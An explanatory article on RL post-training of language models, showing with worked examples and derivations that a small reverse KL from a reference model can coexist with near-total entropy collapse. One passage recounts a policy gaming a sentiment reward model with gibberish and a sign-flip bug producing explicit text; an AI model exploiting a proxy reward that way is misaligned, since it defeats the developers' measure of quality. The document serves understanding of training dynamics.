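# How small the reverse KL from a reference language model can be while entropy collapses

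## What does it mean to keep a language model close to a reference?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers try to fix this with further training, called *post-training*, much of which uses reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

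Reinforcement learning can change a language model a lot, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. So developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the model in training, the *policy*, departs from it. The penalty is usually proportional to a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026. The penalty doesn't necessarily keep the policy's responses varied, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

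### A model as one distribution over responses

A language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, and multiplying them along a response gives the probability of the whole response. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.25, then the two-token response has probability 0.125. For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution over complete responses y. We write q(y|x) for the reference's distribution and π(y|x) for the policy's, and drop the x while the prompt stays the same.

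Real models spread their probability over a huge number of responses. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for a name for a grey cat and only four responses are possible.

| Response | Reference q | Surprisal under q | Policy π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Misty | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| Ash | 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.01 |
| Pebble | 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.01 |

The *surprisal* of a response y is log(1/q(y)), which is larger for less probable responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Token probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add, and the two-token response above has a surprisal of 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 nats.

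*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a model's own responses under that same model. The reference's entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.25 × 2.08 = 1.21 nats. A model that chose evenly among all four names would have an entropy of 1.39 nats, and one that always gave the same name would have an entropy of zero. The policy in the last column is close to zero, at 0.17 nats.

*Cross-entropy* is the average surprisal, under the reference, of responses drawn from the policy. For the names, it is CE(π,q) = 0.97 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 1.39 + 0.02 × 2.08 = 0.73 nats. This is low because the policy almost always produces the name that the reference favours.

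### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and the answer depends on which model supplies the responses for the average.

*Reverse KL*, written KL(π‖q), draws responses from the policy and averages log(π(y)/q(y)). For the cat names:

0.97 × log(0.97/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.25) + 0.02 × log(0.01/0.125) = 0.56 nats

(The same number comes from subtracting the policy's entropy from the cross-entropy, 0.73 − 0.17.)

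*Forward KL*, written KL(q‖π), draws responses from the reference and averages log(q(y)/π(y)):

0.5 × log(0.5/0.97) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.01) + 0.25 × log(0.125/0.01) = 1.10 nats

One figure is about twice the other, even though both compare the same pair of models. This asymmetry is one reason why KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The gap can be much wider. If the policy never produced Pebble, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would stay finite because it averages only over responses the policy produces. If instead the policy produced a response to which the reference gives zero probability, the reverse KL would be infinite.

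Post-training uses the reverse KL partly because it is easy to estimate. The policy already generates responses for computing the reward, so the estimate only requires running the reference over the same responses and subtracting its log-probabilities from the policy's, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers from a fixed dataset, instead minimises a forward KL, with the dataset as the first distribution.

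The sampled estimate is noisy. One draw of Smoky gives +0.66 nats, and one draw of Misty gives −3.22 nats. The true KL is never negative, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that estimates from a limited number of samples can be, even though the estimator is right on average.

### The penalty, and two ways to set it

The standard post-training objective is to find the policy that maximises

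average reward − β × KL(π‖q)

where β, the *KL coefficient*, sets how much reward a nat of divergence must earn to be worth having. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper that trained a version of GPT-2 on human judgments, implemented it by changing the reward of each response from r(x,y) to r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)). Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is exactly β times the reverse KL. The ideal policy for this objective has a known formula, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), though actual training may stop well short of it.

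Developers can fix β in advance. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarisation, with β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL but doesn't determine the KL that training reaches, and they found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare.

Their remedy was a controller that adjusts β to steer the KL toward a target. After each step it computes the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the KL then falls to 9, β drops by 1%. For continuations of story excerpts, about 24 tokens long, they set the target to 6 nats when the reward was for vivid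 description and 10 when it was for positive sentiment. The target acts as a *KL budget*, because the controller keeps raising the KL penalty for as long as the policy exceeds it.

According to Lambert, practice has since gone back to a small fixed β, or to none. Many recipes for reasoning models, where a program rather than a learned model of human taste checks the answer, have dropped the penalty. So have recent recipes for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent model families, don't use the penalty. In Lambert's project on agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

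### Why developers want the reference nearby

The reward is usually a stand-in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which of several responses a person would prefer. The reward model is trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores can be meaningless on other kinds. According to Lambert, when training optimizes the reward too strongly, the score usually keeps rising while independently judged quality improves for a time and then gets worse.

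Ziegler and colleagues trained a model, without the KL term, to continue stories so that a sentiment classifier would rate the text as positive. For several unrelated openings the model produced the same string, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. They then tried an entropy bonus alone, with a target of 30 nats. The strings varied somewhat, but they were still gibberish. The entropy bonus could not replace the reference, which gives such strings very low probability and so makes the KL penalty for producing them large.

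In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the opening. Its prose stayed fluent but lost its variety.

The people who introduced the penalty also hoped it would keep outputs varied. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that it "plays the role of an entropy bonus", besides keeping the policy where the reward model is valid and keeping the text coherent. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two purposes for it. The first was to keep summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training. The second was to encourage exploration and deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", meaning one favoured output or kind of output.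 Whether the penalty does preserve diversity needs separate examination.

### Two ways to lose diversity

*Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in the policy's entropy during training, as in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. This entropy is usually measured per token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in each response and then over responses and prompts. It can differ greatly from the entropy of the whole response, which is a sum over positions. A model with 0.3 nats per token that writes 1,000-token responses has a whole-response entropy of 300 nats.

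Some drop in entropy is desirable. A model that has learned what 7 × 8 is should have almost no entropy left on that question. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore uses "premature entropy collapse" only for a sharp drop that comes while the reward is still below the level it could eventually reach. The paper trains research agents on tasks that can take more than 75 rounds of tool use. Once an agent always makes the same early choice on a task that long, that choice can determine which sources it ever consults.

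Collapse can also weaken the training signal. Common algorithms score each response against others the policy gave to the same prompt, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* notes that near-identical responses leave little to compare. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two preliminary runs with different weights on an entropy-preserving term. The run with the larger weight avoided collapse better and scored higher on test benchmarks. Two runs are weak evidence, but the report's later ablations are generally consistent with this result.

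*Coverage* is how much probability the policy keeps on the responses, or kinds of response, that the reference could produce. People often measure it through success at a task. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one response is correct. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a definition that does not need a task. With the reference as the starting distribution, their *coverage profile* is the probability, as a function of N, that a response drawn from the reference is at most 1/N times as likely under the policy as under the reference. High values mean poor coverage, and N corresponds roughly to the number of attempts allowed.

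The cat names show that a policy can lose most of its entropy without losing much coverage, or lose coverage while keeping most of its entropy. The policy in the table has only about a seventh of the reference's entropy, but it can still produce every name. Pebble would appear at least once in 100 samples with probability 0.63, and the coverage profile is zero for any N above 25. A different policy might never say Smoky and give each of the other names a probability of one third. Its entropy would be 1.10 nats, nine tenths of the reference's, so a developer watching the entropy curve would see little to worry about. But this policy would never produce the name that the reference gave half of the time, so its coverage profile would be 0.5 at every N.

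Lost coverage hinders later training, because reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces. In one test in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model first trained on the correct derivation soon reached about 85% exact matches under such a reward, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

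Even forward KL does not determine how much coverage remains. Chen and colleagues point out that KL is the mean of the log-ratio, while the coverage profile describes its tail, and the same mean is compatible with many different tails. They trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured both quantities against the distribution that generated the data. KL improved steadily, but coverage could get worse as training went on.

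Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses rather than the reference's. The two cat-naming policies have reverse KLs of 0.56 and 0.75 nats from the reference, yet one has lost most of its entropy and the other has lost the reference's most likely answer. This example has only four names, while real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. But a developer who watches a KL curve during training faces the same question of what a small reverse KL implies about the remaining diversity.

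## How can reverse KL stay small while entropy collapses?

Reverse KL is the average surprisal of the policy's responses under the reference, minus their average surprisal under the policy. When the policy collapses onto a few responses, their surprisal under the policy falls towards zero. If the reference gives those responses high probability, their surprisal under the reference falls too, and the difference can stay at a few nats. In the main example below, a policy loses all 88 nats of the reference's entropy at a KL of only 3 nats.

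### The two terms of reverse KL

For a single response y, the log-ratio inside reverse KL is a difference between two surprisals:

log(π(y)/q(y)) = log(1/q(y)) − log(1/π(y))

Now average both sides over responses drawn from the policy. The left side becomes KL(π‖q). On the right, the average of log(1/q(y)) is the cross-entropy and the average of log(1/π(y)) is the policy's entropy, so

KL(π‖q) = CE(π,q) − H(π)

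Subtracting β × KL from the reward therefore adds β × H(π) and subtracts β × CE(π,q). The entropy term rewards the policy for varied responses, and the cross-entropy term penalizes responses that are improbable under the reference.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the KL penalty to dialogue models and described it as two terms. One rewards choices that are likely under the pretrained model, which keeps the conversation realistic. The other acts like an entropy bonus, which is useful because dialogue systems tend to repeat a small number of replies. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the same split and proposes weighting the two terms separately.

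Stiennon and colleagues called the KL term an entropy bonus, and it does include one. But it also penalizes surprisal under the reference, with the same weight, and a policy can reduce that penalty by concentrating on whatever the reference already favours.

### Entropy lost and surprisal saved

How much of a loss of entropy shows up in the KL? Adding and subtracting the reference's entropy, H(q), gives a form that answers this directly:

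KL(π‖q) = [H(q) − H(π)] + [CE(π,q) − H(q)]

The left bracket is the *entropy loss*, the amount by which the policy's entropy falls short of the reference's. The right bracket is the *surprisal change*, which is the average surprisal of the policy's responses, CE(π,q), minus that of the reference's own responses, H(q). Both surprisals are computed from the reference's probabilities. The surprisal change is positive if the policy has moved to responses that are rare under the reference, and negative if it has moved to common ones.

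Both cases occur among the cat names from the previous section. The policy that outputs Smoky 97% of the time has lost 1.045 nats of entropy. Its surprisal change is −0.485 nats because Smoky is the reference's most likely name. This offsets nearly half of the entropy loss and leaves a KL of 0.56 nats. The policy that never outputs Smoky and chooses evenly among the other three names has lost only 0.11 nats of entropy, but its surprisal change is +0.64 nats, which accounts for most of its KL of 0.75 nats.

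The surprisal change is the sum over all responses y of (π(y) − q(y)) × log(1/q(y)). Suppose training moves a small probability ε from response a to response b. The cross-entropy then changes by ε × log(q(a)/q(b)), which is negative whenever b is more probable than a under the reference. If b is a thousand times as probable as a, each 0.01 of probability moved from a to b lowers the cross-entropy by 0.07 nats.

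The fall in surprisal cannot exceed the entropy loss, because KL is never negative. It is also limited by the reference's *mode*, its most likely response. No response has lower surprisal than the mode, so CE(π,q) is at least log(1/p_max), where p_max is the mode's probability. This lower bound is the reference's *min-entropy*. Surprisal can therefore fall by at most H(q) − log(1/p_max), the gap between the reference's entropy and its min-entropy.

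For the cat names, that gap is only 0.52 nats. The gap can be nearly as large as the entropy when the reference has one fairly common response and spreads the rest of its probability over very many others.

### When every response is equally likely

Suppose instead that the reference gives the same probability, 1/N, to each of N possible responses. Every response then has a surprisal of log N. The cross-entropy is log N whatever the policy does, and so is the reference's entropy, which makes the surprisal change zero. What remains is

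KL(π‖q) = H(q) − H(π) = log N − H(π)

If the reference is uniform over N responses, the KL rises by exactly one nat for each nat of entropy the policy loses. A policy that drops half of the responses and chooses evenly among the rest has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the same response has a KL of log N. Capping the KL at K nats would therefore keep the policy's entropy to at least log N − K.

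If the reference were a uniform distribution instead of the pretrained model, the KL penalty would reduce exactly to an entropy bonus. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes this point when comparing KL penalties with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing its task. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes a uniform reference, which encourages random exploration, from a pretrained one, which keeps the policy near its starting behaviour. The paper also notes that people often rely on KL regularisation to counteract collapse.

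A related result comes from *distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) splits the reverse KL from student to teacher into a mode-seeking part and a part that pushes the student's entropy up. As the teacher's distribution gets flatter, the mode-seeking part flattens out and the entropy part dominates, so the student's entropy can rise above the teacher's. In the paper's experiments with large language models, this did not happen on average under reverse KL, perhaps because real teachers' distributions are far from flat.

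If the reference is uniform, the policy's entropy is the reference's entropy minus the KL, so a policy with a KL of 3 nats from a uniform reference with 88 nats of entropy has about 85 nats left. This subtraction doesn't generally hold for language models, because no useful one is uniform over strings of tokens. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, and even among sensible responses some are far more common than others.

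### The cost of always giving one answer

Take a policy that has collapsed completely, so that it gives one response every time. Its entropy is zero, and its cross-entropy is just the surprisal of that response. If the reference gives the response probability p, then

KL(π‖q) = log(1/p)

The KL depends on the reference only through p. The remaining probability, 1 − p, could be spread over three other responses or more than 10^50, and the KL would be the same.

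| Reference probability of the one answer | KL of total collapse onto it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 |

When a policy collapses onto a single answer, the reverse KL is only 2.3 nats higher for each tenfold drop in that answer's reference probability. Ziegler and colleagues set a 10-nat target for positive story continuations. A policy could collapse completely onto one continuation without exceeding that target if the reference gave any continuation a probability of at least 1 in 22,000.

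The reverse KL depends on which response the policy settles on. It is 0.69 nats if the policy always says Smoky and 2.08 if it always says Pebble. Both policies lose the same 1.21 nats of entropy, so the difference comes from the surprisal change, which is −0.52 for Smoky and +0.87 for Pebble.

Slocum and colleagues open with a multiple-choice question for which this kind of collapse would be a real loss. It asks for the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model matched the survey, a policy that always chose the minimum wage would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.55), or 0.60 nats. A policy that chose it 99% of the time and kept the other answers in proportion would have a KL of 0.54 nats. Either policy would almost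 or entirely eliminate the answers that 45% of people chose, at a KL that looks negligible on a training chart.

If one response has the highest reward, a policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on that response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They present the KL penalty as the remedy, but for a fully collapsed policy the penalty is only β × log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of that response. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.3 units of reward, regardless of how much entropy the policy has lost.

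### Restricting the policy to a set of answers

The same reasoning covers a policy that keeps many responses and drops the rest. Let A be any set of responses, let q(A) be the reference's total probability for it, and let q_A be the reference restricted to A, so that q_A(y) = q(y)/q(A). If the policy only ever produces responses in A, then for each of them

log(π(y)/q(y)) = log(π(y)/q_A(y)) + log(1/q(A))

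and averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖q_A) + log(1/q(A))

Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for the case where A is the set of responses that a checking program accepts. The term KL(π‖q_A) is zero only when the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities within A. That policy has the smallest reverse KL from the reference of any policy that stays inside A, and its value is log(1/q(A)). A single answer is the special case where A has one member.

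One of Dymetman's illustrations has five possible outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the reference q. The checker accepts the first three, which make up the set A, so q(A) = 0.5. A policy that produces only those three, in their original proportions, has a reverse KL from the reference of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always produces the output with probability 0.22 has a reverse KL of 1.51 nats. Of this, 0.69 comes from staying inside A, and the other 0.82 comes from dropping the other two accepted outputs.

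Restricting the reference to A gives a reverse KL that depends only on the probability of A. If that probability is 0.05, the reverse KL is 3.0 nats whether A contains one response or 10^38. The policy's remaining entropy is the entropy of the reference conditioned on A.

This effect may not be visible in small models. Another of Dymetman's examples has a vocabulary of three tokens and sequences three tokens long, with 27 possible sequences in all. The reference is only mildly uneven, with an entropy of about 3.1 nats against a maximum of 3.3. The checker accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time. Restricting the reference to accepted sequences lowers the entropy by 1.1 nats, to about 2.0, and gives a reverse KL of log(1/0.35), or 1.05 nats. The entropy loss nearly equals the KL, as the uniform case would suggest.

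### A canned answer among 10^40 others

A lopsided reference behaves very differently. Suppose that a prompt asks for a short poem. With probability 0.05 the reference gives a canned answer, say a stock apology, always in the same words. The other 0.95 lies evenly on 10^40 different poems. (That is how many 40-token texts a writer could produce with ten choices at every token, so it is not an extravagant number.)

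The canned answer has a surprisal of log 20, or 3.00 nats. Each poem has a probability of 0.95/10^40 and a surprisal of 92.15 nats. The reference's entropy is the average:

H(q) = 0.05 × 3.00 + 0.95 × 92.15 = 87.70 nats

Now let the policy collapse completely onto the canned answer. Its entropy is zero and its cross-entropy is 3.00, so

KL(π‖q) = (87.70 − 0) + (3.00 − 87.70) = 87.70 − 84.70 = 3.00 nats

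The policy loses all its entropy, but the drop in average surprisal under the reference cancels about 97% of that loss in the reverse KL. The drop is this large because 95% of the reference's responses have a surprisal of 92.15 nats, and the policy replaces them all with a response whose surprisal is 3.00 nats.

We can also split the choice of response into two steps. The model first chooses between an apology and a poem, and if it chooses a poem, it then chooses which one. Nearly all of the reference's entropy is in the second step. A policy that always apologises never reaches that step, so its entropy is zero, but its KL from the reference depends only on the change in the first step, where the probability of apologising rises from one in twenty to one.

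The reference's entropy doesn't show how small the reverse KL can be after total collapse. If the reference were uniform over the 10^40 poems and never apologised, its entropy would be 92.1 nats, and total collapse onto any one poem would also give a reverse KL of 92.1 nats. Moving 5% of the probability onto an apology lowers the entropy by only about a twentieth, but it lowers the smallest reverse KL for total collapse from 92.1 nats to 3.0. The apology contributes only 0.15 nats to the reference's entropy because entropy is an average weighted by probability.

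A policy can collapse onto a response with only a small reverse KL even if that response isn't good. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user might want only the single best output for tasks such as translation and summarisation. But they note that a model's most likely output is often poor, and that methods that draw on the whole distribution can do substantially better.

### Three policies with the same KL

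The collapsed policy is only one of many that lie 3.0 nats from this reference. Here are two others beside it.

| Policy | Entropy | Entropy loss | Surprisal change | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always apologises | 0 | 87.7 | −84.7 | 3.0 |
| Apologises 5% of the time, otherwise picks from 4.3% of the poems | 84.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Never apologises, picks from 5.3% of the poems | 89.2 | −1.5 | +4.5 | 3.0 |

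The policy in the middle row keeps the reference's balance between apologies and poems but uses fewer poems. Its average surprisal under the reference doesn't change, so its KL equals its entropy loss, as with a uniform reference. It has lost 3.0 of the original 87.7 nats of entropy. About 4 × 10^38 poems remain, so someone who sampled from it for a lifetime would almost certainly never see the same poem twice.

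The policy in the bottom row produces only poems from a set whose total reference probability is 0.05, the same as the apology's. By the rule for sets, its reverse KL is again log 20. Its entropy is higher than the reference's because one in twenty of the reference's responses is the identical apology, which the policy never produces.

Even the individual log-ratios averaged in the KL estimate would not distinguish this last policy from the collapsed one. Both policies give each response they produce exactly 20 times the reference's probability, so every sampled log-ratio is 3.00 nats.

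The two terms of the KL, taken separately, distinguish the policies. The policy that always apologises has an entropy of 0 nats, and the one that never does has an entropy of 89.2 nats. Reading two samples would also reveal the difference, but a developer can record the entropy with almost no extra computation because computing the KL already requires the policy's log-probabilities.

### A small probability for everything

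Some work gives a different reason why the KL penalty guarantees against collapse, which is that it keeps every response possible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, with a KL penalty on each. In an appendix, they start from the same identity, KL = CE − H, but with the signs reversed. They then use the known formula for the ideal policy, which is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). That factor is always positive, so if the reference gives every response some probability, the ideal policy does too. They conclude that the error-writing model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

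The step about positive probability is correct, but it guarantees very little diversity. A policy can apologise 99.9% of the time and spread the remaining 0.1% evenly over all 10^40 poems. Every poem is still possible, but the policy's entropy is 0.10 nats, about a thousandth of the reference's. Its KL is 2.98 nats. This is exactly the ideal policy if every poem earns the same reward and the apology earns 9.85 × β more, which is just under one unit when β = 0.1.

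Dymetman notes that standard language models that generate one token at a time give every sequence some positive probability. Even a model trained without a KL penalty would therefore normally have full support.

Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward choices as the KL coefficient shrinks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that in GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, the KL penalty limits drift from the reference model but doesn't stop the policy from collapsing to a single mode among the high-reward responses.

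Juneja and colleagues use both a KL penalty and a separate entropy bonus in their training objective, each with a coefficient of 0.01. Together, these terms give entropy a weight of 0.02 and cross-entropy a weight of 0.01, so losing a nat of entropy lowers the objective twice as much as reducing cross-entropy by a nat raises it.

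## What is the least reverse KL at which a given amount of entropy can be lost?

The three policies compared in the canned-answer example all have a reverse KL of 3.0 nats, but their entropies run from 0 to 89.2. A developer who reads a KL of 3.0 off a training chart therefore can't work out the policy's entropy from it. What the developer can ask is how low the entropy could be, given the reference and the KL. Put the other way round, this is a minimisation problem. Pick an entropy h below the reference's and find

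the smallest KL(π‖q) over all policies with H(π) ≤ h

As h falls from the reference's entropy towards zero, the least reverse KL at entropy h traces a curve, which we will call the *frontier*. No policy has lower entropy than the frontier at the same KL.

### A guarantee from the most likely response

A rough version of the answer takes one line. The cross-entropy CE(π,q) is never below the reference's min-entropy, log(1/p_max), and entropy is cross-entropy minus KL. Every policy with a KL of at most K therefore has

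H(π) ≥ log(1/p_max) − K

The guaranteed entropy is the reference's min-entropy minus the KL budget. Using the reference's entropy instead can greatly overstate the guarantee. In the canned-answer example, where the reference apologises 5% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from 10^40 poems, the entropy is 87.7 nats and the min-entropy is 3.0. By this argument, a KL budget of 2 nats guarantees 1 nat of entropy, and a budget of 3 nats guarantees none.

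The bound is much tighter for the four cat names, because the min-entropy (0.69 nats) is a large part of the entropy (1.21 nats). The policy that outputs Smoky 97% of the time has a KL of 0.56 nats, so the bound implies an entropy of at least 0.13 nats. The actual entropy is 0.17 nats.

*A Note on a Characterization of Rényi Measures* (Shayevitz, 2010) shows that the minimum of KL(π‖q) + H(π) over all π is log(1/p_max). A policy that always outputs the mode of q reaches this minimum, so no stronger guarantee of this form is possible.

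Using the bound requires p_max, which is hard to find for a language model. Any response with known reference probability p shows that the min-entropy is at most log(1/p), but a lower bound is harder to get because it requires ruling out more likely responses. If p_max were above about 0.0047, 1,000 samples from the reference would contain the most likely response at least twice with probability 95% or more. A thousand samples without a repeat are therefore decent evidence that the min-entropy is above 5.4 nats. Similar evidence for 10 nats would take about 100,000 samples for a single prompt.

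### The policies on the frontier

The exact answer comes from a Lagrangian. Attach a multiplier λ to the entropy constraint and μ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and look for a stationary point of

KL(π‖q) + λ(H(π) − h) + μ(Σπ(y) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

log(π(y)/q(y)) + 1 − λ(log π(y) + 1) + μ = 0

so (1 − λ) log π(y) equals log q(y) plus a constant. Writing α for 1/(1 − λ), we get

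π(y) = q(y)^α / Σ q(y′)^α

This is the *power distribution*, which we will write q_α. It takes the reference's probability of each whole response, raises it to the power α and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At α = 1 it is the reference. Above 1 it favours responses that were already likely, and as α grows it approaches a policy that always gives the mode. (Lowering the sampling temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it generally produces a different distribution over whole responses.)

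The Lagrangian alone doesn't prove that these policies are the best. Mixing two collapsed policies gives a more varied one, so the policies with entropy at most h don't form a convex set, and a stationary point in such a set needn't be a minimum. An identity closes the gap. Let ψ(α) = log Σ q(y)^α, so that log q_α(y) = α log q(y) − ψ(α). Substituting this into KL(π‖q_α), and replacing the cross-entropy by KL plus entropy, gives for every policy π

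KL(π‖q_α) = α KL(π‖q) + (α − 1) H(π) + ψ(α)

The left side is zero when π is q_α and positive otherwise. Suppose α is above 1, and compare q_α with any other policy whose entropy is no higher. The entropy term on the right is no larger for that policy, but the right side as a whole must be positive instead of zero, so KL(π‖q) must be larger. Therefore q_α is the unique policy with the smallest reverse KL from the reference among all policies with entropy at most H(q_α).

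This result predates language-model training. Bercher (2012), in *A simple probabilistic construction yielding generalized entropies and divergences*, fixes the entropy at a given value and proves in much the same way that only the power distribution minimises the reverse KL. He calls it the *escort distribution*, a name from statistical physics. Information theorists usually call it a *tilted distribution*.

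### How much entropy each nat of KL can remove

The function ψ also gives the position of every point on the frontier. Its derivative ψ′(α) is the average of log q(y) under q_α, which is minus the cross-entropy CE(q_α,q). Hence

H(q_α) = ψ(α) − αψ′(α)

KL(q_α‖q) = (α − 1)ψ′(α) − ψ(α)

Differentiating once more brings in ψ″(α), the variance of the reference's surprisal over responses drawn from q_α. The entropy changes with α at the rate −αψ″ and the KL at the rate (α − 1)ψ″. Beirami, Calderbank and colleagues (2018), in *A Characterization of Guesswork on Swiftly Tilting Curves*, prove both formulas for strings of independent characters, though the calculus doesn't depend on independence. Dividing one by the other cancels the variance:

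dH/dKL = −α/(α − 1)

Near the reference, at α = 1.01, the policy can lose entropy 101 times as fast as its KL rises. This ratio falls to 2 at α = 2 and approaches 1 as α grows and the policy nears the mode.

The canned-answer example shows how fast this happens. All the poems are equally likely, so a power distribution keeps them equally likely and only changes how often the policy apologises.

| α | Probability of apologising | KL | Entropy left | Nats of entropy lost per further nat of KL |
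|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 87.7 | unbounded |
| 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 82.0 | 101 |
| 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 70.7 | 51 |
| 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 17.1 | 21 |
| 1.10 | 0.997 | 2.97 | 0.25 | 11 |
| no limit | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 1 |

Raising α from 1 to just 1.05 makes the apology more likely than all the poems combined. The change multiplies each response's weight by its probability to the power 0.05. This factor is 0.86 for the apology and 0.01 for a poem, which has a probability of about 10^−40. The odds of a poem against an apology therefore fall by a factor of 86, from 19:1 to about 0.22:1.

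We can check that row directly. The policy writes a poem with probability 0.180 and apologises with probability 0.820. The choice between the two has an entropy of 0.47 nats. Picking a poem adds 92.1 nats whenever the policy gets that far, which contributes 0.180 × 92.1 = 16.6. The total is 17.1. The KL comes only from the changed choice between apology and poem:

0.820 × log(0.820/0.05) + 0.180 × log(0.180/0.95) = 1.99 nats

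So with a KL of at most 2 nats, the policy's entropy can fall to about 17 nats but no lower. That is much higher than the 1 nat the min-entropy bound guarantees, but the policy has still lost four fifths of its entropy. It loses nearly half at a KL of 0.83, when it apologises half the time.

If m responses tie for most likely, the power distributions approach the uniform distribution over those m, and their entropy never falls below log m. A policy can go lower only by dropping some of the tied responses, and it then moves along the line H = log(1/p_max) − K, losing one nat of entropy for each nat of KL. If the reference is uniform, every response ties, all the power distributions are the same, and the entire frontier is that line.

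### Small budgets and the variance of surprisal

How steep the frontier is near the reference depends on one number. Let V be the variance of surprisal over the reference's own responses, which is ψ″(1). Information theorists call it the *varentropy*. For α = 1 + ε with small ε, the formulas above give an entropy loss of about Vε and a KL of about Vε²/2. Eliminating ε,

largest entropy loss at a small budget K ≈ √(2VK)

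The KL is quadratic in ε but the entropy loss is linear, so losing half as much entropy requires about a quarter of the KL. Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, derive the same relation by fixing the entropy change and finding the least KL. For small δ, the least KL at which the entropy can change by δ is about δ²/(2V).

The cat names have a V of 0.33, so a KL of 0.01 nats allows an entropy loss of about 0.08. In the canned-answer example, surprisal takes only two values, 3.0 and 92.2, and

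V = 0.05 × 0.95 × (92.15 − 3.00)² = 378

At K = 0.01, the approximation gives a loss of 2.7 nats and the exact frontier gives 3.0. A KL of 0.01 nats is far below the targets of several nats that Ziegler and colleagues used.

By K = 1 the approximation gives a loss of 27 nats, but the exact loss is 46, so the approximation is too inaccurate to use at ordinary training budgets. It does show that references with a large V are more at risk, such as one that mixes a few stock answers with many rare ones. If a reference's responses all have similar surprisal, V is small and entropy falls slowly at first.

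Reeb and Wolf prove that V is less than ¼ log²(d − 1) + 1 when there are d possible responses, and that V can come very close to this bound. The distribution with the largest V gives one response slightly more than half of the probability and spreads the rest evenly. It is similar to the canned-answer reference, but with a higher probability on the apology.

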